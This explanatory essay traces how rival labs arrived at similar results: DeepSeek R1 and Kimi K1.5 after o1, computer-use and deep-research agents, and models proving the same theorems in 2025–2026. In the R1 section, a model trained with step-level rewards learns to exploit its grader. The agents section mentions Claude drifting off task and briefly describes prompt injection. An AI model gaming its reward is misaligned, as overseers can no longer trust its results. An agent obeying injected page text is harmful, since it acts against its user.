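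The largest of these was V3-Base, the pretrained version of V3, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. The January 2025 paper put R1-Zero's final accuracy on the AIME at 71.0%, or 86.7% using the most common answer from 64 attempts. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, raised the single-attempt figure to 77.9%. This moved R1-Zero from slightly below o1's September 2024 score of 74.4% to slightly above it. Other scores, such as 95.9% on a set of MATH problems, did not change.

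R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although the model was not rewarded for length. It also began to check and revise its own work. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. OpenAI had described the same habits in o1. Because these habits can develop without examples, two models can share them without having learned them from the same source.

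R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this in R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions, many of them cleaned-up R1-Zero outputs. It then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language, though this reward slightly lowered performance. Next it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples from the resulting model and 200,000 examples of other tasks, fine-tuned V3-Base on all of them, and ran another round of reinforcement learning.

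All this cost little compared with pretraining. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. Together, R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data took 147,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $294,000, about a twentieth of the cost of training V3, the base model. Computing time therefore explains little of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. DeepSeek spent much of that time finding out what worked and finishing a good enough base model. It released V3 only in late December, according to Live Science's *Chinese researchers just built an open-source rival to ChatGPT in 2 months*.

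### K1.5 and R1 side by side

Moonshot's method was similar in outline and different in most details.

| | R1 | K1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | text | text and images |
| Before reinforcement learning | thousands of long solutions (none for R1-Zero) | a small set of long solutions |
| Check on mathematics | rules compare the final answers | a trained model compares the final answers |
| Check on programming | test cases | test cases |
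| Algorithm | GRPO | a form of mirror descent |
| Value model | no | no |
| Step-level rewards | tried and dropped | no |
| Tree search | tried and dropped | no |
| Penalty for long answers | no | yes |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 77.5% |

GRPO and Moonshot's algorithm both compare each solution's reward with the average for its group, but only GRPO divides the difference by the standard deviation. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, Moonshot's algorithm gives values of +0.5 and −0.5, while GRPO gives +1 and −1. Moonshot's algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the change in a solution's log-probability, instead of using clipping as GRPO does.

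The companies also treated answer length differently. DeepSeek let answers grow freely, while Moonshot gradually introduced a bonus of up to 0.5 for the shortest correct answer in a group and an equal penalty for the longest. The Decoder reports that Moonshot also developed ways to transfer what the model had learned from long reasoning to versions that give shorter answers, such as having a model answer several times and keeping the shortest correct attempt.

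The most interesting similarity is that both left out step-level rewards and tree search. Published research before o1 and speculation about Q* had pointed toward these methods, and DeepSeek tried them. With step-level rewards, it had trouble defining a step and judging whether a step was right, and the model learned to exploit the grader. DeepSeek modeled its tree search on AlphaGo, using a value model to guide it. But a language model has far more possible continuations than a Go player has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the system.

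Both companies also had a reason to avoid a value model altogether. A long chain of thought often contains a mistake that the reasoning model later corrects. A value model scoring the unfinished text would penalize the mistake, although making mistakes and recovering from them is part of what the reasoning model needs to learn.

DeepSeek and Moonshot could have arrived at this simpler design separately by finding that the alternatives did not work. They could also have taken the same hint from OpenAI's o1 announcement, which described reinforcement learning on a chain of thought and showed examples that did not branch. The shared design is therefore weak evidence that either company copied the other, or that they would have found it without o1.

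### Whether one copied the other

R1 and K1.5 were very probably developed independently. The hour between their announcements was far too short for copying. A leak some months earlier is hard to rule out, because the companies recruit from the same small group of researchers. But the two differ in their algorithm, how they check mathematics and how they treat length, and someone working from a leaked recipe would have had little reason to change these.

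Most of what DeepSeek and Moonshot had in common was public. Moonshot could read about GRPO's group average in DeepSeek's February 2024 paper, and similar methods are older still. Both companies also knew of o1 and compared their models with it. Their work counts as a multiple discovery only of how to reproduce o1's capability, since o1 had already shown that the capability was possible.

### What the news of o1 was worth

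In its January paper, DeepSeek credits OpenAI's o1 models as the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and says no earlier method had matched them. This does not establish that DeepSeek needed o1. DeepSeek may already have been on its way to the same approach, it may have been helped by knowing that the approach worked, or it may have used o1's outputs.

DeepSeek was certainly close to developing the technique. It had GRPO, experience in training models for mathematics, and a large base model under development. One experiment might even show that it had the technique first. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024, by reinforcement learning alone and reached 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's description could mean that the experiment took place before o1's launch, but it more likely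 means only that Alibaba had released the base model before then. DeepSeek's stated purpose was to use a base model that could not have been trained on a reasoning model's outputs, and the results include a competition held in February 2025.

Some of DeepSeek's important experiments seem to have come after o1. DeepSeek first got large gains from reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model and on its own larger models. The smaller model appears to have been Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released a week after o1-preview.

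Knowing that a rival has made a method work is especially valuable to a team whose early attempts have failed. Suppose a team gives a method a 30% chance of working at scale, and expects that even a method that works at scale would fail half of all small trials. After four failures, the team should lower its estimate to under 3%, and it would probably use its chips for something else. If a rival has just shown that the method works, the team can instead conclude from the same failures that it needs a larger model or a better setup. DeepSeek was in roughly this position after its trials on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, although it hasn't said whether o1 is the reason it continued.

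The signal also helps a small company focus its work. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* finds it notable that R1 came close to o1 although DeepSeek reportedly had only 100 to 150 engineers. A company of that size could not pursue every idea about reasoning at full scale, and after September 2024 it had much less need to.

The timing fits this explanation. No rival released a comparable model in the nearly ten months between the Q* report and o1-preview, but two companies matched o1-preview within 11 weeks of its release. Rivals could learn from the rumor that something promising existed, but the announcement showed how well it worked and that more computation would improve it further.

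But base models were also improving quickly in 2024. If reinforcement learning works only on a sufficiently good base model, and several companies had one by that autumn, they might have released reasoning models at about the same time even without o1. DeepSeek's failures with small models support this explanation. Both o1's release and better base models probably contributed, but their effects can't be cleanly separated from a single case. The speed of the other companies is easier to explain if o1 influenced them, because Google, which had AlphaProof in July and plenty of chips, released its first general reasoning model only after OpenAI's.

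### Whether DeepSeek inherited the ability from OpenAI's outputs

The third explanation is distillation. OpenAI alleges it, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" for it without giving details, according to Fortune (2025). Distillation can be very effective. A 32-billion-weight Alibaba model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, while the same base model solved 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. A follower able to copy o1's reasoning would have had good reason to do so.

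OpenAI had hidden that reasoning, though, and a summary is much less useful for training. R1-Zero did not imitate any solutions during its reinforcement learning, and V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. That text may still have included answers from older OpenAI models that people had posted online. Those answers could have made V3-Base somewhat better at mathematics, but could not have contained o1's long chains of thought.

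Other groups have since obtained strong results with similar reinforcement learning. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI examples, but he thought the replications showed that its method probably did not need them. Copied outputs may have improved R1 as a product, but they do not explain well how R1-Zero learned to reason.

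So DeepSeek mostly reinvented a method that it already knew could work. OpenAI had given it a rough direction, much as DeepMind's talk had guided the University of Washington group that built RoseTTAFold. The case comes fairly close to testing the second level of secrecy, at which developers publish nothing technical but still sell their products. OpenAI kept nearly all of the method secret, and DeepSeek outscored o1-preview on the AIME 69 days after o1-preview's release. The test is imperfect because OpenAI did disclose the general approach, Reuters had reported on the project, and followers could draw on years of published research, some of it from OpenAI.

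## Computer-use and deep-research agents, 2024–2025

An agent takes actions, such as opening a web page, and uses each result to choose the next action, whereas a reasoning model only answers in text. Between October 2024 and April 2025, six companies launched two kinds of agents. Computer-use agents operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, and deep-research agents search the web and write a report. Both ideas had already been public for years, and the companies trained their agents differently.

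### Agents that operate a screen

When a user gives a computer-use agent a task, the software around the model takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model writes some reasoning and then a command, such as a click at pixel coordinates (640, 212). The software performs the click and takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model judges the task finished. The agent in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) also stops to ask the user before sensitive steps such as entering login details.

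The model has to convert what it sees into coordinates, and Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training Claude to count pixels accurately as critical. Because the model sees only separate screenshots, it can miss a notification that disappears between two of them. At launch, Claude could not drag or zoom. While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude once switched from a coding task to looking at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

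Developers mostly reported results on two public tests, OSWorld and WebVoyager. OSWorld has 369 tasks on a full operating system, such as combining PDFs from emails (The Decoder's example). A program checks the computer's state at the end of each task, and people succeed about 72% of the time. WebVoyager has mostly simpler tasks on live websites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

| Agent | Launch | OSWorld, 15 steps | OSWorld, more steps | WebVoyager |
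|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 14.9% | 22.0% | – |
| Google's Project Mariner | 11 December 2024 | – | – | 83.5% |
| ByteDance's UI-TARS | 21 January 2025 | 22.7% | 24.6% | – |
| OpenAI's Operator | 23 January 2025 | – | 38.1% | 87.0% |

Before Claude, the best model working only from screenshots had scored just under 8% on OSWorld. Three months after Claude, OpenAI's Operator beat it by 16 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from Operator being allowed up to 200 steps, since OpenAI found that its score rose with the step limit. UI-TARS (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) beat Claude at both 15 and 50 steps.

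Mariner is harder to compare because it was a Chrome extension that worked only in the active tab and read the page's text and code as well as its pixels (Hassabis, 2024, *Introducing Gemini 2.0*). OpenAI's comparison lists an earlier web-only agent that had already reached 87.0% on WebVoyager. Operator matched that score using only the screen, a mouse and a keyboard, which also let it work outside a browser.

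By late 2026 the best models had passed the human score on the original OSWorld. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% on it, but 75.7% on a version that checks more than 2,800 intermediate goals. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore about 2 points apart, compared with 16 points on a different test in January 2025.

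### Agents that write research reports

Suppose a user asks which countries subsidize heat pumps and how well the subsidies have worked. A deep-research agent first plans the work, perhaps by listing countries and the figures it needs for each. It then searches the web and reads promising results. If one page mentions an official evaluation, the agent can search for that next. After several minutes or longer, it writes a report with links to the pages it used.

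Sixty pages of 3,000 tokens each come to 180,000 tokens, which exceeds GPT-4o's context window, so an agent reading that much needs a longer window or has to condense its notes as it goes.

Google launched Deep Research on 11 December 2024, the same day as Mariner. Data Phoenix notes that some users could already use Deep Research, while Mariner had a waitlist. OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025, Perplexity on 14 February, xAI on 17 February and Anthropic on 15 April. OpenAI and Perplexity also called their versions "deep research", while xAI chose DeepSearch and Anthropic chose Research.

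The shared name shows that companies paid attention to each other's products. But a company can rename a product quickly, so the name is not evidence of when the work began or whether anyone copied a method.

Within 12 days, Perplexity's agent was close to OpenAI's on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by specialists. Perplexity reported 21.1% and OpenAI 26.6%. OpenAI's agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online that OpenAI published in April 2025. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within about a point of it.

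### Older agents of both kinds

In 2017 Tianlin Shi, Andrej Karpathy and colleagues at Stanford and OpenAI published World of Bits, a collection of small web tasks such as filling in a form. Their agents received the page as pixels and text and responded with mouse and keyboard actions, but they did much worse than people even on very simple pages. Seven years later Anthropic sold a product that used essentially the same loop.

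WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, is an equally direct ancestor of deep research. It was a version of GPT-3 that used text commands to search, follow links and save quotations, and then wrote an answer with references. OpenAI trained it on examples of people doing the same task. Raters preferred its best answers to those people's answers 56% of the time.

In September 2022 the start-up Adept, whose founders had come from Google and OpenAI, demonstrated ACT-1, a Transformer that clicked, typed and scrolled through websites. It worked through a Chrome extension, as Mariner later did. Academic groups were working on the problem too. Qin and colleagues describe SeeAct, from 2024, which prompted an image-reading version of GPT-4 to browse like a person. They also cite World of Bits, WebGPT and Claude's computer use as earlier work.

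Public benchmarks gave developers shared targets. WebArena, which sets tasks on sites modeled on common kinds of real websites, appeared in 2023, and WebVoyager and OSWorld followed in 2024. Tasks that a program can check are also useful for reinforcement learning, as were the mathematics problems DeepSeek used to train R1.

The products all built on the same earlier public work, so no company discovered the general idea of computer use or automated web research in late 2024. Each company still had to find out how to train an agent that worked well enough to release.

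### Better vision and reasoning

Karpathy said in a 2025 interview that the early work on web agents had come too soon. An agent that doesn't start from a language model presses keys and clicks almost at random, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from, whereas one that has already learned what a "Submit" button does succeeds often enough to improve.

Language models had that knowledge by 2022, but they could not process images of a screen. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4 that read images in September 2023. Google followed with Gemini that December, and Anthropic with Claude 3 in March 2024. Anthropic says its earlier work on images and tool use laid the groundwork for computer use. Hassabis lists multimodal reasoning, long context, planning and tool use among the abilities behind Google's agents.

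Small improvements in these abilities add up over a long task, as they do over a chain of thought. In a 50-action task, raising the accuracy of each action from 95% to 99% increases the chance of making no mistakes from 8% to 61%. Agents can sometimes notice a mistake and recover, so the change is less abrupt in practice, but recovering also depends on seeing the screen correctly and reasoning about what went wrong.

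Several companies had been improving general models at a similar pace, and those models became good enough for agents at about the same time, which largely explains the timing. No leak is needed to explain why they all then tried an old idea, although a leak could have helped any one of them make it work.

Developers could release a first product without reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Neither Claude 3.5 Sonnet nor Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google used for Deep Research at launch, was a reasoning model like o1. OpenAI used this training for both of its agents, which probably explains some of Operator's advantage over Claude.

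### Similar products with different training

Anthropic trained Claude to use computers on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. It was surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software. OpenAI combined GPT-4o's vision with reinforcement learning to build Operator, which still had trouble with unfamiliar programs. Operator succeeded in all 10 attempts at adding a grocery list to a to-do app, but in only 4 of 10 at formatting text in an online editor.

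ByteDance published much more about its method. Qin and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL, an open Alibaba model that reads images, and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens. The data included descriptions of buttons and menus, records of people and programs completing tasks, and reasoning informed by 6 million tutorials. The model then attempted new tasks on hundreds of virtual machines, and ByteDance used rules, another model and human reviewers to select good attempts for further training.

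Annotators also found mistakes in the model's attempts and supplied the right action. ByteDance trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from Stanford. If $s$ is the situation on screen, $a^+$ the corrected action and $a^-$ the mistake, training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_0(a^+\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_0(a^-\mid s)}\right),$$

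where $\pi$ gives the current model's probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives those of a fixed earlier copy, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At first the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the model makes the corrected action twice as likely and the mistake half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63. Unlike GRPO, this method needs no score for the attempt as a whole, only a judgment about which of two actions was better.

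The deep-research agents also had similar interfaces but worked differently. OpenAI trained a version of its o3 reasoning model on browsing tasks. Anthropic used a lead agent that divided the question among several other agents, which searched in parallel and reported back.

Some of OpenAI's product required no new training. Within about 24 hours of its launch, engineers at Hugging Face connected an existing model to a simple text browser and wrote software to run the model in a loop. They could use o1, which OpenAI was selling, and browsing tools that Microsoft had already published. Their agent scored 55% on GAIA, a test of questions that require several steps and tools, compared with 67% for OpenAI's. A rival could therefore copy most of what users saw within a day. The remaining 12-point gap probably depended partly on training that OpenAI had not disclosed.

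### When the work began

Reports from before the launches are better evidence of independence than the launch dates. In February 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was developing agents that could take over a user's device, eight months before Anthropic released its own. On 26 October 2024, four days after Anthropic's launch, The Information reported that Google was preparing a browser agent called Jarvis. Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner* confirms that this project became Mariner.

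OpenAI clearly did not get the idea from Claude's launch, and Google could hardly have gone from nothing to a planned product in four days. Anthropic gives no start date, but it describes much trial and error before its first breakthrough. The same reports also show that information was getting out, since Anthropic could have read in February that OpenAI was working on such agents, although Adept had demonstrated one long before.

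ByteDance's independence is less certain, because it published 91 days after Anthropic and measured its model against Claude. Training alone would have fit easily into that time, since a 72-billion-weight model trained on 50 billion tokens takes roughly $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 30 hours on 512 GPUs that each perform 400 trillion a second. Collecting and correcting the data would have taken much longer, so ByteDance had probably started before Anthropic published. UI-TARS and Operator were released two days apart, which is too little time for either developer to have copied the other.

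Isa Fulford, who helped develop OpenAI's deep-research agent, said in February 2025 that the project had begun about a year earlier, when the company's reasoning models were first doing well internally. That would put its start well before Google launched its own agent. Perplexity and xAI launched after both companies, and Perplexity already ran a search product that wrote cited answers, so it had much less to build. Anthropic launched last, four months after Google, partly because Claude had no web search until March 2025, so the delay is poor evidence that Anthropic had trouble finding a method.

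### Early and late launches

Companies also choose when to release what they have. Anthropic said it launched computer use while the feature was still slow and unreliable because it preferred to deal with safety problems before its models became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. One such problem is prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes instructions in a web page's text for the user's. In January 2025 The Information reported that concern about these attacks had delayed OpenAI's agent, Operator. If so, the 93 days between the two launches partly reflect how much risk each company would accept.

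OpenAI had a launch date in mind for Operator before Google announced Mariner. *Analyzing OpenAI Operator* recounts a Bloomberg report from late 2024 that Operator was expected as early as January, the month it launched. Google's announcement therefore probably did not determine the launch month, though Anthropic's may have.

Pressure from rivals can also speed up a launch. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released deep research six days later, but Altman had not said which releases he meant. In December 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, less than a month after GPT-5.1 and soon after Altman had declared a "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red, according to Fortune (2025).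 Her denial doesn't rule out a hurried release, because a company can bring forward a model that it has been developing for months.

Delays are sometimes easier to confirm. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6 Astra after a security incident at Hugging Face.

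## Rival labs' models proving the same theorems, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, models from rival companies solved several of the same mathematical problems. The companies dated some of the solutions to the day, so mathematics provides better dates than product launches do. The theorems are results that AI produced, not techniques for building it, so they show how closely rival systems match but not how one developer learned a method from another. They also make it harder to decide what counts as an independent discovery.

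### Olympiad problems and First Proof

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Updates!*, notes that all the AIs struggled with the sixth and hardest problem. This weakens the matching scores as evidence of similarity, because any model that could solve the first five problems but not the sixth would have scored the same.

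In February 2026, a group of mathematicians posted First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research, along with encrypted answers. They released the key about a week later. OpenAI judged that its model had probably solved five problems (4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). DeepMind's system solved six (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), according to most of the experts DeepMind consulted. Three problems appear on both lists. If one system solved five of the ten problems at random and another solved six, they would have $5 \times 6 / 10 = 3$ in common on average. The two systems therefore performed about equally well overall, but they overlapped no more than chance would predict. Ten problems are too few to rule out some similarity in which problems the systems can solve.

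### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves up to three variables, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Trying all the settings takes $2^n$ steps. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm that takes about $1.618^n$. With 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about $10^{30}$ to $10^{21}$, but adding another 100 variables still multiplies it by $10^{21}$.

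In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger version of it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

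OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each refuted ETH by finding a faster algorithm. Apart from smaller factors, both papers give its running time as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

The fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ replaces the constant $c$ and shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, which ETH rules out. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0.46 when $n$ is $10^{100}$ and 0.08 when $n$ is $10^{10{,}000}$. The $O$ also omits a constant factor, and Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every setting only above $10^{10{,}000}$ variables.

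The identical running times suggest that the two proofs are closely related. Any exponent that grows more slowly than $n$ would have refuted ETH, so two unrelated algorithms would be unlikely to have the same unusual one.

The papers still differ in places. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the settings that meet every condition, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both companies checked their results with Lean, software that verifies each step of a proof written in its own programming language. Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem, while OpenAI's covers a slightly slower algorithm, with $(\log\log n)^2$ in place of $\log\log n$, which is still fast enough to refute ETH.

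The models could also draw on the same published tools. Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day it came out, and Cook quotes Kintali's list of the proof's ingredients. One is sparsification, which breaks a formula into many formulas with fewer conditions. Impagliazzo and Paturi developed it with Francis Zane around the time they proposed ETH.

About a month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (described in Cook 2026). They used OpenAI's ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own. Although they had the advantage of knowing that ETH was false, such a short proof suggests that the refutation could have been found some time ago, and that researchers had mostly built on the hypothesis instead of trying to refute it.

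### Two discoveries on 16 October

OpenAI and Anthropic both date their refutation to 16 October 2026. Anthropic says its model needed 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies announced their results on 26 October, OpenAI first. Novaknown cites a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

If these dates are right, neither company could have worked from the other's finished proof. A leak could at most have revealed that the other was trying. But the dates come from the companies themselves. If Anthropic found its proof later than it says, it could have heard about OpenAI's success during the ten days of rewriting. It could hardly have started after OpenAI's announcement, because it released a paper and a Lean proof the same day.

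A same-day discovery by chance is less unlikely than it looks, because both companies were working on many problems. OpenAI had released solutions to 372 of them earlier that month, according to Самойлова (2026), in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*. If two companies solve the same 100 problems over the same 100 days, each solving one a day in its own random order, they will on average solve one problem on the same day. The other 99 would look like single discoveries, as Merton's forestalled multiples do.

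### VP and VNP

On 23 November the same two companies proved another conjecture, about the determinant and permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both are sums of products that take one entry from each row and column, but in the determinant half of these products have a minus sign.

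Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that computers can find the determinant quickly, despite the huge number of products in its formula. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. He defined VP as the class of calculations that need relatively few additions and multiplications, and VNP as a class that includes everything in VP as well as the permanent. Showing that the permanent always needs too many operations to belong to VP therefore proves that the two classes are different.

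"Too many" means more than any polynomial in $n$, the number of rows. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of operations that each company proved necessary:

$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)} \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{5/4}\right)}.$$

A polynomial $n^k$ equals $e^{k \log n}$, so $e^{(\log n)^c}$ eventually exceeds it for any $c$ above 1. If $\log n$ is 1,000, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ is 10,000 and $(\log n)^{5/4}$ is about 5,600. Without the constants hidden by $\Omega$, Anthropic's bound is $n^{10}$ and OpenAI's is about $n^{5.6}$. Both are far below the roughly $2^n$ operations that the best known method takes.

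A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), gives the other details:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Release | first | 3 hours 47 minutes later |
| Paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Lean proof | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Power of $\log n$ in the bound | 4/3 | 5/4 |

OpenAI's paper also extends its bound to circuits that only approximate the permanent, though its Lean proof doesn't cover that part.

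Accounts differ on how similar the proofs are. 凤凰网 describes them as two different routes. Aaronson, who works in this field, thought after a first look that the techniques were similar. Both proofs involve some form of compression and finish with diagonalization, a 19th-century method. In its simplest form, diagonalization constructs an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second in another, and so on, so the object cannot be on the list. Aaronson's judgment is better evidence of how similar the proofs are than their differences in length and bounds, since two proofs can share a strategy despite such differences.

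OpenAI is unlikely to have adapted Anthropic's proof in under four hours, and a copy would probably have kept Anthropic's stronger bound. OpenAI says it had its result on 6 November but gave no evidence for that date, and it left the question of priority to mathematicians. If the date is right, OpenAI held its proof for 17 days and released it within hours of Anthropic's. The short gap would then reflect how quickly OpenAI reacted to Anthropic's announcement rather than the time between the two discoveries.

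The companies were also reading each other's published work. According to 凤凰网, the more than 100 references in Anthropic's paper include a manuscript by OpenAI.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Two months earlier, a rumor had prompted OpenAI to attempt one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = \nu\,\Delta\mathbf{u} - \nabla p + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0.$$

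Here $\mathbf{u}$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $\mathbf{f}$ any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as the velocity becomes infinite. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for the answer.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that singularities can form, produced by an internal model more capable than any it had released. Twelve hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced solutions to several closely related problems, including one about fluids with no viscosity. He had found them with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Buckmaster and Alpöge were collaborating privately, not on behalf of Anthropic.

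Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, reports Buckmaster's account of a call with OpenAI researchers on 6 September. Buckmaster says that after repeated questions, the researchers admitted they had begun only in the past week, after hearing rumors that Anthropic was about to announce a solution. By his account, they had first pointed the model toward a different approach, but it ended up with the one he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI wrote in its own announcement that it took up the problem because of the rumors. It says it started on 1 September, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

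The dispute is about whether OpenAI had more than rumors. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data, but the company did not answer his question about training. He did not claim to know that OpenAI had used their work.

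Sebastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's project, denied that the company had used Buckmaster and Alpöge's prompts or proofs to direct its models. He said that neither OpenAI's researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its public release, and he acknowledged their priority. His denial does not directly address training. Scientific American (2026) notes that the origins of an AI's mathematical ideas are very hard to trace.

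The shared approach can be explained without any private data. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years constructing singularities with a carefully chosen outside force, the $\mathbf{f}$ in the equations, and both teams relied heavily on their published work. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI took a route so few people were pursuing. But OpenAI had as many as 10,000 agents working on different parts and versions of the problem, and some could easily have tried a promising method from the literature.

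The rumor was also wrong, since Anthropic had not solved the problem and Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved only related ones. It still served as a signal that a solution existed, and OpenAI's agents found one in 88 hours, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). Kahn gives estimates of the computing cost from about $2 million to $22.5 million. A company can't spend that much on every famous problem, so even a false report of a rival's success can change which ones it attempts.

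OpenAI could respond this fast because it already had a capable enough model and only needed to run it. Matching a new training technique usually takes longer, as it did when DeepSeek and others followed o1, because the follower has to build something first.

### One model, two teams

In July 2026 two teams used the same model to solve a problem in quantum cryptography on the same day. The problem was about unclonable encryption, which relies on the impossibility of perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. An attacker intercepts an encrypted message and splits it into two parts before learning the key. Two accomplices then each receive one part and the key, and the attack succeeds only if both recover the message. For a one-bit message, they can succeed half the time against any scheme by agreeing on a guess. A secure scheme keeps them from doing noticeably better.

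Researchers had known since 2019 what such a scheme should achieve, but existing ones were inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions. The new papers prove that an efficient scheme for a single bit works without those assumptions. Its key is a randomly chosen Pauli operator, one of a standard set of quantum measurements with two possible outcomes. The sender prepares a state that is certain to give one outcome for a 0 and the other for a 1. There are $4^n - 1$ such operators on $n$ quantum bits, so 10 quantum bits allow more than a million keys.

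Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted their paper on 23 July at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. Neither team knew of the other, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Both teams credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same talk at a research institute earlier that month.

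The teams used the model differently. Ragavan ran it in two-hour rounds, checking its progress and redirecting it between them, and got a complete solution in the sixth. Ananth and Sahai used software from UCLA that has models propose solutions and then criticize them. Anne Broadbent and colleagues had already published a scheme closely related to both teams' work on 8 July, with a proof for only some cases. Ananth noticed the similarity just before posting his paper.

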